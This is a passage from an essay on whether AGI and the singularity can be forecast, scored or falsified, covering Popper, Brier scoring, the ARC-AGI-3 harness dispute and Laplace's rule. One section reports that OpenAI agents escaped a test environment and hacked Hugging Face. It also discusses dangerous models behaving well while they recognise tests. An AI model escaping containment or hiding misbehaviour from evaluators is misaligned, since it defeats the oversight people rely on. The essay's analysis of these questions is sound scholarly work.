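In a 2017 blog post, *The same old historicism, now on AI*, Perone applies this criticism to Kurzweil. He objects to futurists' claim that their predictions are scientific. He does not argue that the predictions are false, and he thinks some came close to what happened.

The philosopher Mark Silcox is less sure that the singularity belongs among the prophecies. His *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places speculation about it on the border between Popper's two categories. People regard the singularity both as a product of human ingenuity, something like an engineering project, and as a sign of the permanent limits of human reason, since nobody could understand what came afterwards. Vinge's forecast fits this description rather well, because his claim about building superhuman machines concerns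 what engineers can do, while his claim that "the human era" will then end is a prophecy. Silcox concludes that imagining life among superior AIs calls for even more scepticism about our grasp of history than Popper showed.

Fisher and Severini report that the systems theorist Graeme Donald Snooks accuses Kurzweil and others of unscientific "historicism", Popper's term, because their models cannot support their conclusions. But Snooks proposes a more dynamic model of human and cosmic development, and Popper would have objected to that too, since he thought it misguided to try to predict the course of history at all.

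### The man who predicted the wheel

Two later philosophers restated the argument in forms many readers find clearer. In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre, who credits the idea to Popper, imagines a man in the Old Stone Age predicting that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. When his companion asks what a wheel is, the man describes the rim, spokes and hub, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel because he has just invented it. MacIntyre concludes that predicting a radically new concept is incoherent, since anyone who can state the prediction already has the concept.

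The wheel suits MacIntyre's argument because a good description of a wheel is nearly a set of instructions for making one. But people described flying machines for centuries without knowing how to build one. The argument therefore rules out predicting inventions that nobody can yet conceive, but not predicting ones that people can describe by what they would do. Superhuman intelligence is of the second kind. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine in 1966 without being able to build one, and his definition contains no instructions for doing so.

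The physicist David Deutsch, in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), distinguishes prediction from prophecy, though differently from Popper. For Deutsch, a prediction follows from a good explanation of how something works, while a prophecy claims to know what nobody can know yet. His main example is the results of future discoveries. In 1900 nobody could have allowed for the effects of nuclear physics or computer science, because neither field existed. A forecaster of that time would have left these effects out altogether rather than given them a low probability.

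Deutsch also believes that artificial general intelligence is possible, and he sees no conflict. He bases the belief on the universality of computation, the principle that a suitable computer can simulate any physical process, including those in the brain. This principle supports the claim that people could build such a machine, but it gives no basis for predicting when they will learn how.

### Four things to predict about a discovery

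Forecasters make at least four kinds of claim about future discoveries, and Popper's proof does not apply to all of them in the same way, although he writes as if the growth of knowledge were a single thing that we either can or cannot predict. The table illustrates these claims with heavier-than-air flight, as someone might have considered it in 1750.

| Claim | Example from 1750 | Does Popper's proof rule it out? |
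|---|---|---|
| What the discovery will be | How to shape a wing and steer the machine | Yes, if the answer needs ideas that nobody has yet |
| That somebody will make it | People will fly one day | No |
| When it will come | They will fly by about 1900 | No, but the date depends on unknown steps |
| What performance will result | They will fly faster than a horse can run | No |

Popper's proof is strongest against predictions of the content of future knowledge, but even there its force depends partly on how knowledge is defined. In 1871 the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev described three undiscovered elements, including their approximate atomic weights, and chemists found all three within fifteen years. A follower of Popper can say that Mendeleev did not predict future knowledge, because he already had the knowledge and others merely confirmed it.

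Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects to this reasoning. If "future knowledge" means whatever we don't know now, then by definition we don't know any of it now. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells his class that they will get some answers wrong, because nobody can know the answers to questions he doesn't know the answers to. The professor hasn't shown that the exam contains any such questions. Similarly, Popper's definition doesn't show how much of what people will know in a century is unknowable today.

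The article concedes that a great deal of future knowledge is probably unpredictable, since past generations failed to anticipate so much. But that conclusion comes from experience and leaves room for exceptions. This seems right about the short argument, though the formal proof adds a reason why a society cannot calculate all its own results in advance.

Still, a predictor that can't work out its future results may know a good deal about them. The woman with the two 50-digit numbers knows before she starts that the product will have 99 or 100 digits. She can tell from the last digits whether it will be odd, and estimate when she will finish. Something similar holds for processes that Stephen Wolfram called computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to run them. According to *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019), Israeli and Goldenfeld showed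 that some of these processes can be predicted at a coarser level, without the small details.

Predictions that some discovery will be made are coarse in this sense. The Mises Wire article mentions people at the beginning of the twentieth century who foresaw television without knowing how to make a television set. McDonough uses Malthus to support Popper, but one of the writers Malthus was attacking, the Marquis de Condorcet, provides another example. Condorcet had predicted that small plots of land would come to yield far more food. He knew no more than Malthus did about twentieth-century fertilisers, but he expected knowledge to keep growing, and he was right about food.

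But the woman doing the multiplication has a great advantage over Condorcet, because a theorem guarantees that her answer will have 99 or 100 digits. No theorem guarantees that farmers or engineers will find what they are looking for, so the forecaster needs some other reason to think it is possible. Birds gave people reason to think flight was possible, and the human brain gives us reason to think human-level machine intelligence is, unless Searle or Penrose is right that a machine cannot do what a brain does. Nobody has a comparable example of a mind that surpasses people at every intellectual activity.

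Dates are harder to predict, because the forecaster has to know how many steps remain and how difficult each will be. The Human Genome Project began in 1990, was planned to take fifteen years, and finished two years early. Its scientists already knew what they had to do and mainly needed to do it faster. In contrast, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as moonshine in a speech in September 1933. Leo Szilard said he thought of the nuclear chain reaction after reading a newspaper report of that speech. Rutherford knew more about the atom than almost anyone alive, but he lacked this one idea, which could have occurred to someone at any time.

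Predicting dates is still logically possible. If discoveries came at a regular enough rate, a forecaster could estimate a date without knowing what any of them would be. Only the historical record can show whether discoveries are that regular.

Predictions of performance have the best record so far. Moore's law held for decades, although nobody in 1972 knew how to make the chips of 2022. Any version of Popper's argument that rules out such predictions is therefore wrong. But predicting performance supports a singularity forecast only with a premise linking the two. For that link, Kurzweil relied on a prediction of content. He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, and he was wrong in the way Popper would have expected, because the breakthroughs came from elsewhere.

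The five-step argument is therefore weakest in the move from the second step to the third. Unpredictable knowledge influences history, but it does not follow that it determines every feature of history we might want to forecast. An unforeseen discovery could always upset a forecast, but this makes forecasts uncertain, whereas Popper set out to show that they are impossible. The futurist Anders Sandberg also thinks Popper's critique goes too far in places, according to the abstract of his talk *Popper vs macrohistory* (Sandberg 2021).

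*Predictions* (2009), an essay on the social sciences, is more moderate. It accepts predictions of limited outcomes if they are based on known causes and give a range of possibilities with estimated probabilities. It rejects all forecasts of a society's total state that are derived from laws of change. A machine passing a stated test by 2029 is a limited outcome, though Kurzweil's trend is not quite a known cause. A transformation of all human life in 2045 is much closer to a total state.

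### Does the route matter?

Vinge anticipated part of this debate in 1983, when he called the process leading to the singularity unpredictable but "not important". He thus predicted that somebody would succeed without predicting what they would discover.

A forecaster may be able to predict superhuman intelligence without knowing how it will be achieved, since there may be several routes to it. Vinge listed four in 1993. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each has a 30% chance of succeeding by some date. If the routes are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 76%. A forecaster could then be fairly confident of the result while doubting each route. But if all four depend on the same undiscovered idea, they succeed or fail together, and the chance is still 30%. Vinge's routes fall between these two cases, since three of them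 depend largely on better hardware.

He also gave a reason to expect people to keep trying. Fisher and Severini note that by 1993 he was arguing that superhuman machines would bring such advantages that people would stop at nothing to build them first. Forecasts can affect whether they come true. McDonough points out that Marx helped to defeat his own prophecy by publishing it, because capitalists could read about the faults of capitalism and take steps to prevent a revolution. A forecast of transformative AI may instead help to fulfil itself, as Moore's law did for chips, because, as Fisher and Severini observe, belief in it puts pressure on developers to get there before their rivals.

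But competition explains only why people would try, and they could still fail. Vinge also cannot ignore the process once he gives a date, because his date rested on the trend in hardware and so assumed that faster machines would be a large part of the solution. Biological improvement of the brain, the route that depended least on hardware, could have taken a very different length of time. The process also determines the kind of singularity, since improved human brains are a different outcome from machines that overtake us.

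### Predicting the win but not the moves

A related argument concerns the period after superhuman intelligence exists. Vinge wrote in 1993 that science-fiction writers had begun to feel an "opaque wall" across the future, because they could not write convincingly about minds greater than their own. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, offers a short proof that no person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligent system. Anyone who could do so could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

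The proof is not quite complete, because somebody might predict the system's decisions by running a copy of it on a faster computer, without becoming any smarter. Even if we accept the proof, it shows only that nobody can predict all the decisions. Yampolskiy acknowledges that people might predict some of them, or do better than chance.

Yampolskiy also describes a "weird balance" between unpredictable actions and predictable outcomes, a phrase he borrows from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The programmers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, did not know which move it would make on a given turn, but they knew it would try to win, and Yampolskiy adds that it won. A spectator who can barely play chess can often predict the winner by betting on the stronger player, without being able to guess a single move.

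Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal, but that was not enough to predict whether it would win. It lost its 1996 match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by four points to two, and won the 1997 rematch by only three and a half to two and a half. To foresee either result, the programmers also needed to know how strong it was relative to Kasparov, and they could learn that only from games. The spectator who bets on the stronger player likewise relies on past results, which don't exist for a machine that nobody has built.

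A further objection is that the spectator has to know what the player wants. The rules of chess define winning, but Yampolskiy points out that in most real cases people may not know a system's goal precisely, or may know it only in abstract terms such as "make the world better". A forecaster could then be sure that the machine will succeed without knowing what the world will look like afterwards.

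Yampolskiy collects several replies to this difficulty. One is that if we found a giant alien machine of unknown purpose, we might still recognise its superconducting cables as an efficient way to carry electricity, because carrying electricity helps with many goals. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light for a similar reason. He also suggests that we could predict more by asking what values its creators are likely to hold, since it would have the power to arrange the world accordingly. That works only if the creators manage to give it the values they intend. Michael Nielsen, a physicist, proposes ruling out whatever the laws of physics forbid. One objection is that people in the tenth century could not have set limits on the twentieth, and we may be no better placed to know the true laws of the universe.

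These replies weaken Vinge's claim that we can't foresee anything beyond the singularity, but they keep the predictions very general. They don't help predict whether or when anyone will build a superintelligence, because they all assume that one already exists.

The same reasoning may fail for the people trying to build it, because capable people can pursue an impossible goal. The world's AI researchers together know far more than any one forecaster, so perhaps an observer can expect them to succeed without knowing how, as the spectator expects the stronger player to win. Vinge's claim about the process comes close to this. But alchemists were also clever, numerous and highly motivated, and they spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold. Chemistry now explains why no chemical reagent can do that. An observer in 1500 who trusted in the alchemists' combined ability would have been wrong,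 and could have found this out only by learning something about lead.

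## Can a forecast about the distant future be tested before its date?

Anyone can test a forecast by waiting for its date, but people have to judge a forecast for 2045 long before then. Critics often say that Singularitarian forecasts are not falsifiable, meaning that no possible observation could contradict them. Popper made falsifiability his criterion for whether a theory is scientific, in work separate from his argument against predicting history.

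The mathematician Haggstrom (2017) calls Popper's falsifiability criterion a valuable and standard part of how we think about science, but he uses the word "vulgopopperianism" for cruder versions of Popper's ideas. It would be crude, for example, to conclude that a claim is false because nobody can test it. Popper's criterion separates scientific claims from other claims, and a claim that fails it can still be true.

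### Three statements about 2045

Whether a forecast is falsifiable depends heavily on its wording.

| Statement | What would contradict it | When |
|---|---|---|
| A singularity will come. | Proof that it is impossible, or the end of technological civilisation | No fixed date |
| It will come by 2045. | No singularity by the end of 2045 | 1 January 2046 |
| There is a 30% chance that it will come by 2045. | Nothing | Never |

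Waiting can never refute the first statement, that a singularity will come someday, because it could still come the next year. Penrose or someone like him might refute it, though, by proving that machines cannot think. A single singularity would refute the denial, "no singularity will ever come", but no amount of waiting could establish it. A critic who accepts only falsifiable claims therefore has to prefer the denial, for a reason unrelated to machines.

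The second statement does best by Popper's standard, but the decisive test comes too late to help anyone plan. Earlier evidence can count against it without contradicting it. If computers stopped getting cheaper in 2035, the forecast would look less likely, but a much better algorithm found in 2044 could still make it come true.

The third statement is compatible with both outcomes, because events with a 30% chance often happen, though they usually don't.

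### Scoring a probability

Probabilistic forecasts can still earn better or worse scores. The American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known scoring method in 1950. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if the event happens and 0.3² = 0.09 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

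A single score is very little evidence of a forecaster's skill. If 2045 passes without a singularity, someone who gave it a 1% chance will score better than someone who gave it 30%, but 30% may still have been the right figure on the evidence available.

A set of forecasts is more informative than a single one. Suppose a forecaster gives ten independent events a 30% chance each. If three of them happen, her average score is (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09)/10 = 0.21. If eight happen, it is 0.41, much worse than the 0.25 she could have got by saying 50% every time. If her probabilities were right, eight or more events would happen in only about one in 600 such sets. We could therefore reasonably conclude that her probabilities were wrong, even though no single outcome would be enough to show it.

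A forecaster also gets her best expected Brier score, where lower is better, by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes 30%, she expects to score 0.21 by saying so, and 0.25 by saying either 10% or 50%.

It is hard to find other forecasts whose accuracy would show how far to trust a singularity forecast. A good record of predicting chip prices a year ahead may not carry over to predictions about 2045. A hundred forecasts about AI in 2045 would be more relevant, but nobody could score most of them until then, and they would depend on many of the same causes. If AI research stalled, most would fail together, so the hundred might amount to only a few independent tests.

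### Does "singularity" have a definite meaning?

To score the forecast at all, people in 2046 would have to agree on whether a singularity had come. A philosophical trilemma published in 2023 denies that the word is clear enough. It offers Singularitarians three options and finds a fault in each:

- If they mean "singularity" literally, as a point where a quantity becomes infinite, then it is an artefact of the mathematics and will probably never occur in nature.
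- If they mean it as a metaphor for radical change, then their hypothesis goes beyond the data, which fit logistic growth as well as exponential growth.
- If they mean neither, then the word is nonsense, and claims that contain it are unfalsifiable and pseudoscientific.

The recommended remedy is to stop using the concept.

Few forecasters would choose the literal meaning, and Kurzweil explicitly rejects it. But his position is inconsistent under the trilemma, because the best fit to his chart of evolutionary milestones is a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2029.

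Most of them fall under the second option, where the argument shifts from the meaning of the word to the evidence. The objection that the data don't decide between two curves has no bearing on whether the word is clear. According to the trilemma, the metaphorical singularity is also probably false, because a natural law makes all growth logistic. But when later data contradict a logistic forecast, the trilemma's explanation is a fault in the fitting program, the forecaster's choices or the data, never in the law, which makes the law no easier to falsify than the singularity.

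The third option depends on the assumption that a word without an agreed meaning has no meaning. Eden had the same worry before he found features common to the careful accounts, and he complains that critics often attack film plots instead of those accounts. Even on the trilemma's own terms, machines could become superhuman if all talk of a singularity is nonsense, so a forecaster can drop the word and say what the machines will do.

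Vagueness, then, is a fault of particular forecasts, and the forecaster can usually fix it, though the more precise forecast may miss the event that made it interesting. Kurzweil forecasts a billionfold increase in civilisation's computing power, which people could measure in 2045. But computing power could grow that much while most people lived much as they do now, and his number would then be right without the event he expected. Eden's definition has the opposite problem, because if ordinary measures of intelligence lose their meaning, it is hard to say what anyone should measure. He lists as an open question whether we can prove that AIs are becoming more intelligent.

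### One model, two scores

People can agree on the measurements and still disagree about whether a forecast has come true, as a dispute in September 2026 showed. OpenAI had just launched GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here, experts disagree*. If he was right, AGI had arrived about three years earlier than Kurzweil forecast.

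Brockman pointed to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% on one set-up and 99.9% on another.

The set-ups differ in the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and controls what information it retains. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. Memory made a larger difference than reasoning effort. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its effort was set to "none".

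OpenAI had argued for the second kind of set-up in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company complained that the official harness threw away a model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI trains its models to use this kind of memory and sells them with it.

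ARC Prize says it keeps its own harness so that every company's model faces the same conditions, and because it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

Both positions are reasonable because they answer different questions, but mixing them gives meaningless results. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that it was among the outlets that compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%.

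Reports also disagree about who can use the better set-up. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* says rival developers cannot access the adapter, while TNW says it relies on documented features that any developer can call. TNW adds that Nvidia built a harness, and that a rival model, Claude Opus 5, went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level with it.

Whether a forecast that "an AI will score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026" was right would therefore have depended on a detail that most forecasters would have left out. Forecasters would also have needed to say whose figures count, and as of what date. TNW reports that OpenAI changed five published figures after the launch, including Astra's hallucination rate, which went from 4.2% to 2% and back.

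More careful wording can settle disputes of this kind, but whether any score on these games amounts to AGI is harder to settle. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it said a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it says the games, with their fixed rules and closed goals, lack the complexity of the real world. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* quotes OpenAI's charter, whose definition of AGI requires systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A machine could meet either definition without meeting the other.

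Others also disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, the consultancy Forrester classes the model as an early form of AGI because it learns, collaborates and builds tools, while the AGI Society thinks the published evidence does not yet justify the claim.

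In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Forrester accuses sceptics of moving the goalposts. He cites the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who helped to write a definition of AGI and then turned to ten requirements from a bet, some of which look to Forrester more like superintelligence. The complaint would be fair if a sceptic switched definitions after the result. But a bet that lists its requirements in advance is about the best known protection against that, even if the requirements are severe.

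### Early results and late claims

Some forecasts fail long before their date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to nearly two thousand years of world population and found that it reached infinity in late 2026. A simplified version of their curve, x = C/(T − t), starting from 3 billion people in 1960, gives these figures:

| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
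|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.5 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 11.9 | about 7 |

People could tell before 2026 that the curve had stopped working, because the formula that gave that date also gave a population for every earlier year.

Kurzweil's forecast is harder to test before its date. His formula for computing power was badly wrong for 2023, but he could keep the date of 2045 because no formula connects the price of computing with the Singularity.

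Successful predictions can also be uninformative. An early result supports a theory only to the extent that it was more likely under that theory than under its rivals. Kurzweil expected computers to keep getting cheaper, but so did almost everyone who thinks there will be no singularity, so the falling price of computers is only weak evidence for either view.

ARC Prize took a greater risk by making a prediction that was specific enough to be wrong and concerned something its designers thought important about intelligence. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, it expected AI to need many more moves than people to solve the same games. With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize reported that its hypothesis had failed, at least for frontier models.

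The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit organisation that studies forecasting, uses conditional questions to find early results that matter. Forecasters estimate the chance of a distant event, then estimate it again on the assumption that some nearer event does or does not happen. Suppose the nearer event is that machines can do the whole job of an AI researcher by 2030. With invented figures for two forecasters, the answers might be:

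| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the 2030 event | 70% | 20% |
| Chance of a singularity by 2045 if it happens | 75% | 30% |
| Chance of a singularity by 2045 if it doesn't | 25% | 5% |
| Overall chance of a singularity by 2045 | 60% | 10% |

Ann and Ben start 50 percentage points apart. If the event happens by 2030, they will still be 45 points apart, but if it doesn't, the gap will shrink to 20, which would settle much more of their disagreement.

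The overall figure must equal the average of the two conditional figures, weighted by the chances that the nearer event does and doesn't happen. For Ann that is 0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 25% = 60%. If success would raise her forecast, failure must lower it, so she can't plan to become more confident whatever happens.

However, conditional questions only partly test a forecast. In 2030 observers can check whether the event happened and whether Ann changed her estimate to 25% as she said she would, but not whether 25% was the right figure.

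### Are arguments for AI catastrophe unfalsifiable?

The most heated recent argument about early tests is over Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They claim that a superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would have goals alien to ours and would kill everyone while pursuing them.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that a theory of how AI training works should make predictions about existing systems. They call a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligence "functionally unfalsifiable". They say Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee language models, or how easily companies would make them friendly, and later insisted that their theory had always been compatible with both. They compare suspecting today's friendly models of hidden motives to suspecting a colleague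 who brings in homemade cookies of trying to poison the office.

Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is unfalsifiable, but they also argue that the evidence so far goes against it. They say "Y&S's theory would most naturally predict" that people would catch AI plotting to kill everyone, yet millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, do. These complaints are in some tension, because if that evidence counts against the theory, the theory is falsifiable. They are consistent only if Yudkowsky and Soares once made a prediction and later withdrew it, and Barnett and colleagues leave open whether the pair did that or were too vague from the start.

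*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, by S.K., answers that essay point by point. S.K. argues that no existing model could survive without people or take over the world, so one that tried would gain nothing. A hostile model would therefore behave as well today as a friendly one, and we can learn little from their good behaviour. S.K. also thinks that alien drives have already appeared, such as one ChatGPT version's obsession with spirals.

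The reply is sound up to a point, but anyone who treats bad behaviour as evidence of danger has to treat its absence as some evidence of safety. Suppose a test would catch a dangerous model misbehaving 10% of the time and a safe model 1% of the time. A clean result is then 0.99/0.90 = 1.1 times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one. One clean test is therefore very weak evidence, but twenty independent ones would favour safety by a factor of nearly seven. If dangerous models recognise tests and behave well in all of them, the twenty are not independent and the evidence doesn't accumulate. The dispute is about how often, under the theory, a dangerous model should slip up before it is strong enough to win. The theory would be much easier to test if Yudkowsky and Soares gave a figure.

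Other defenders argue that the theory doesn't need to provide such a figure. Adler, reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains the book's distinction between hard calls and easy calls. When superintelligence will arrive and how it would defeat us are hard calls, because small changes could alter the answer. The eventual outcome is an easy call, just as anyone can predict, without tracking individual molecules, that an ice cube in a cup of water will melt.

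But people are confident that an ice cube will melt because they have seen many melt and understand why, whereas for superintelligence they have only the theory. According to a review in Lawfare, the book leaves open how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether a hostile AI would win, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The analogy assumes answers to all three questions.

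Some defenders also point out that if optimists and pessimists expect the same observations until superintelligence arrives, the claim that it will be safe is as untestable as the claim that it will be dangerous. But Barnett and colleagues expect AI to pass through stages at which it can partly resist control, much as Microsoft is powerful but can't conquer the world, and they expect people to notice and fix problems at those stages. We can check whether people do so as the stages arrive.

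An early test may have arrived already. Information Age mentions that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Pessimists can point to this as a case of machines breaking out of their limits, while optimists can answer that the agents were not trying to kill anyone and that OpenAI has since strengthened its protections. The incident is less helpful in settling the argument than it might have been, because neither side had said beforehand what such an event would mean.

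A commenter on an earlier post about Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, titled *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, rejected the charge of unfalsifiability. But the commenter granted that the book would have been more impressive if it had made bold near-term predictions that came true.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

All these tests assume that the forecast does not affect the outcome. Moore's law did affect the outcome it predicted, as Nordmann pointed out. Making a new generation of chips requires new machines, materials and design software from many companies, and none of them wants to pay for its part years before the others are ready. From the 1990s, the industry published road maps that set out what everyone would have to deliver, and by when, for the trend to continue. The companies used the forecast as a shared timetable, which helped make it true.

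The success of Moore's law is therefore weaker evidence for Kurzweil than it looks, because the trend did not continue by itself. Belief alone could not sustain a trend either, since the road maps also called for ever faster clock speeds, and speeds largely stopped rising in the mid-2000s because the chips got too hot.

When forecasts are self-fulfilling, a forecaster can also improve her expected Brier score by announcing a probability she knows to be false. Suppose that announcing a probability p changes the real chance of the event to 0.2 + 0.6p, because investors respond to the announcement. The only accurate forecast is 50%, which makes the real chance 50% and has an expected score of 0.25. If she announces 100%, the real chance becomes 80%, and her expected score improves to 0.8 × 0² + 0.2 × 1² = 0.20.

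When people act on a warning, they can make the predicted outcome less likely. Live Science reports that AI executives have jointly called for a slowdown in AI research. If they get one, forecasts of superintelligence within a few years could fail partly because people in the industry believed them. In 2030 it would be hard to tell such a forecast from one that had been wrong all along.

A conditional forecast avoids some of this trouble. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is conditional, so never building superintelligence wouldn't refute it. Only building it and surviving would. That test is clear, but nobody could use it to confirm the forecast, because everyone would be dead if the forecast were right.

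### How other sciences test single events

Scientists often study events that happened only once or won't happen for a long time, and they can test their hypotheses without observing the event itself. *Thinking in Predictions* gives the example of why our ancestors began to walk upright. One hypothesis is that it helped them see over tall grass, and another is that it freed their hands to carry food and infants. The two hypotheses predict different things about the fossil record. If the earliest upright walkers turn out to have lived in woodland, that would be evidence against the first hypothesis.

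A future event has left no traces to examine, so astronomers predict it from well-tested laws and observations of its causes. In December 2004 they estimated a chance of up to 2.7% that the asteroid Apophis would hit the Earth in April 2029. Within days, they found the asteroid in older images, calculated its orbit more precisely and ruled out a collision on that date. They could trust the calculation because the same laws had worked for many other bodies.

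Singularitarians have no comparable law, but Good's intelligence explosion describes a cause that should have visible effects beforehand, since progress should speed up as machines take over more of the research. If machines were doing most of the research and progress stayed at its old pace despite steady or rising budgets, that would be strong evidence against the explosion. Such evidence could appear years before the date of any forecast that depends on the explosion.

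## Can a probability be given to an event without precedent?

An insurer can estimate how likely a driver is to crash next year without foreseeing any particular crash, because it has records of many similar drivers. Statisticians call such a set of past cases a reference class. No singularity has happened, so a forecaster has to estimate its probability from cases of something else, and the estimate depends heavily on which cases she chooses.

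### Prophecies, inventions and growth

Ordinary events raise a milder form of the problem, because each belongs to many classes. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), suggest that estimates of a driver's risk might vary by 20% with the choice of past data, which insurers can tolerate. The problem is harder in politics. When people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, no country had ever left it, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that the case still belonged among failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements and forced changes of currency.

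Critics who compare Kurzweil to a preacher can class the singularity with prophecies that the world would end or change completely by a stated date. Followers of the American preacher William Miller, for example, expected the Second Coming on 22 October 1844, and it didn't happen. A list of a hundred such failures and no successes would suggest that another such prophecy has about a 1% chance of coming true. But the list measures how well prophets predict, and putting Kurzweil on it assumes that his evidence is no better than Miller's, which is the point in dispute. The list also can't include a correct prophecy of the end of the world, because nobody would be left to record it.

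The record of major inventions is more favorable to these forecasts. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, listed eleven ambitious goals that serious scientific fields had set themselves, with a median completion time of 75 years. Most people date AI research from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so it would reach its goal in 2031 if it took the median time. Davidson admits that the list is biased because it contains only successes. It omits, for example, the alchemists' attempts to make gold.

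A third class is past changes in the rate of economic growth. In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson divided human history into three modes of growth: hunting, farming and industry. He estimated that each mode multiplied world output by a few hundred, and that each grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. After another change of that size, the economy would double in days or weeks. Hanson took the pattern as weak evidence that a new mode might appear within a century.

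This class contains only two changes, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry, and it can give two different estimates. Two changes in roughly 10,000 years imply a 0.4% chance of a change in any twenty-year period. Measured by economic growth instead, there has been about one change for every few hundredfold increase in output, or about eight doublings. The world economy now doubles roughly every twenty years, so the chance of a change in the next twenty is about 12%. The second method suits Hanson's theory better, because a modern year contains far more economic activity than an ancient one, but the historical record does not settle which method to use. A new growth mode also need not involve superhuman intelligence.

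### Laplace's rule of succession

Perhaps a forecaster could avoid borrowing cases by using only AI's own record. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for situations in which someone knows nothing except a run of past results. His example was the sunrise. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising every day, and that before the first observation every value of this chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the probability of success on the next trial is then

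(s + 1)/(n + 2).

The rule amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so after three sunrises in a row, the chance of a fourth is 80% instead of 100%.

Suppose that each year of AI research is a trial, and that success means AGI. Davidson defines this strictly, as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. From 1956 to 2026 there were 70 failures. The chance of another failure next year is 71/72, the year after that 72/73, and so on. Over twenty years the product is

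71/72 × 72/73 × … × 90/91 = 71/91 = 78%,

which leaves a 22% chance of AGI by 2046.

Counting in months hardly changes this result. With 840 failures behind us and 240 trials ahead, the chance is still 22%, because it is roughly the share of all trials, past and future, that lie ahead. The choice of unit therefore matters much less than whether the trials come at a steady pace, as years do, or are speeding up.

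Someone who thinks computing power drives AI might count one trial each time the largest training run, the computation used to develop a single system, doubles. Davidson gives figures for this up to 2036. He starts with the computing that one dollar bought in 1956 and measures past growth up to GPT-3, which cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020. The price of computing fell by a factor of 10¹¹ in between, so the largest run doubled about 59 times. He expects the price to fall another hundredfold by 2036 and considers spending of either $100 million or $100 billion on the largest run by then.

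He also mentions a reason to start counting later. If an AGI needs about as much computing power as a brain, and its developers must run it for two weeks to get it working, they need at least 10²¹ operations. Failures with less computing would then tell us little. Laplace's rule gives these results for the period from 2020 to 2036:

| What counts as a trial | Failures by 2020 | Trials from 2020 to 2036 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
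|---|---|---|---|
| A year since 1956 | 64 | 16 | 20% |
| A doubling since 1956, with $100 million spent | 59 | 11 | 15% |
| A doubling since 1956, with $100 billion spent | 59 | 21 | 26% |
| A doubling since 10²¹ operations, with $100 million spent | 8 | 11 | 55% |
| A doubling since 10²¹ operations, with $100 billion spent | 8 | 21 | 70% |

The same rule, applied to the same failure to build AGI, gives probabilities from 15% to 70%, and nothing in Laplace's reasoning shows which row is right. The lower spending figure is already out of date, since Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. But every row except the first relies on extrapolating trends in spending and computing prices, although the method was supposed to need only the record of failures.

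### Davidson's semi-informative priors

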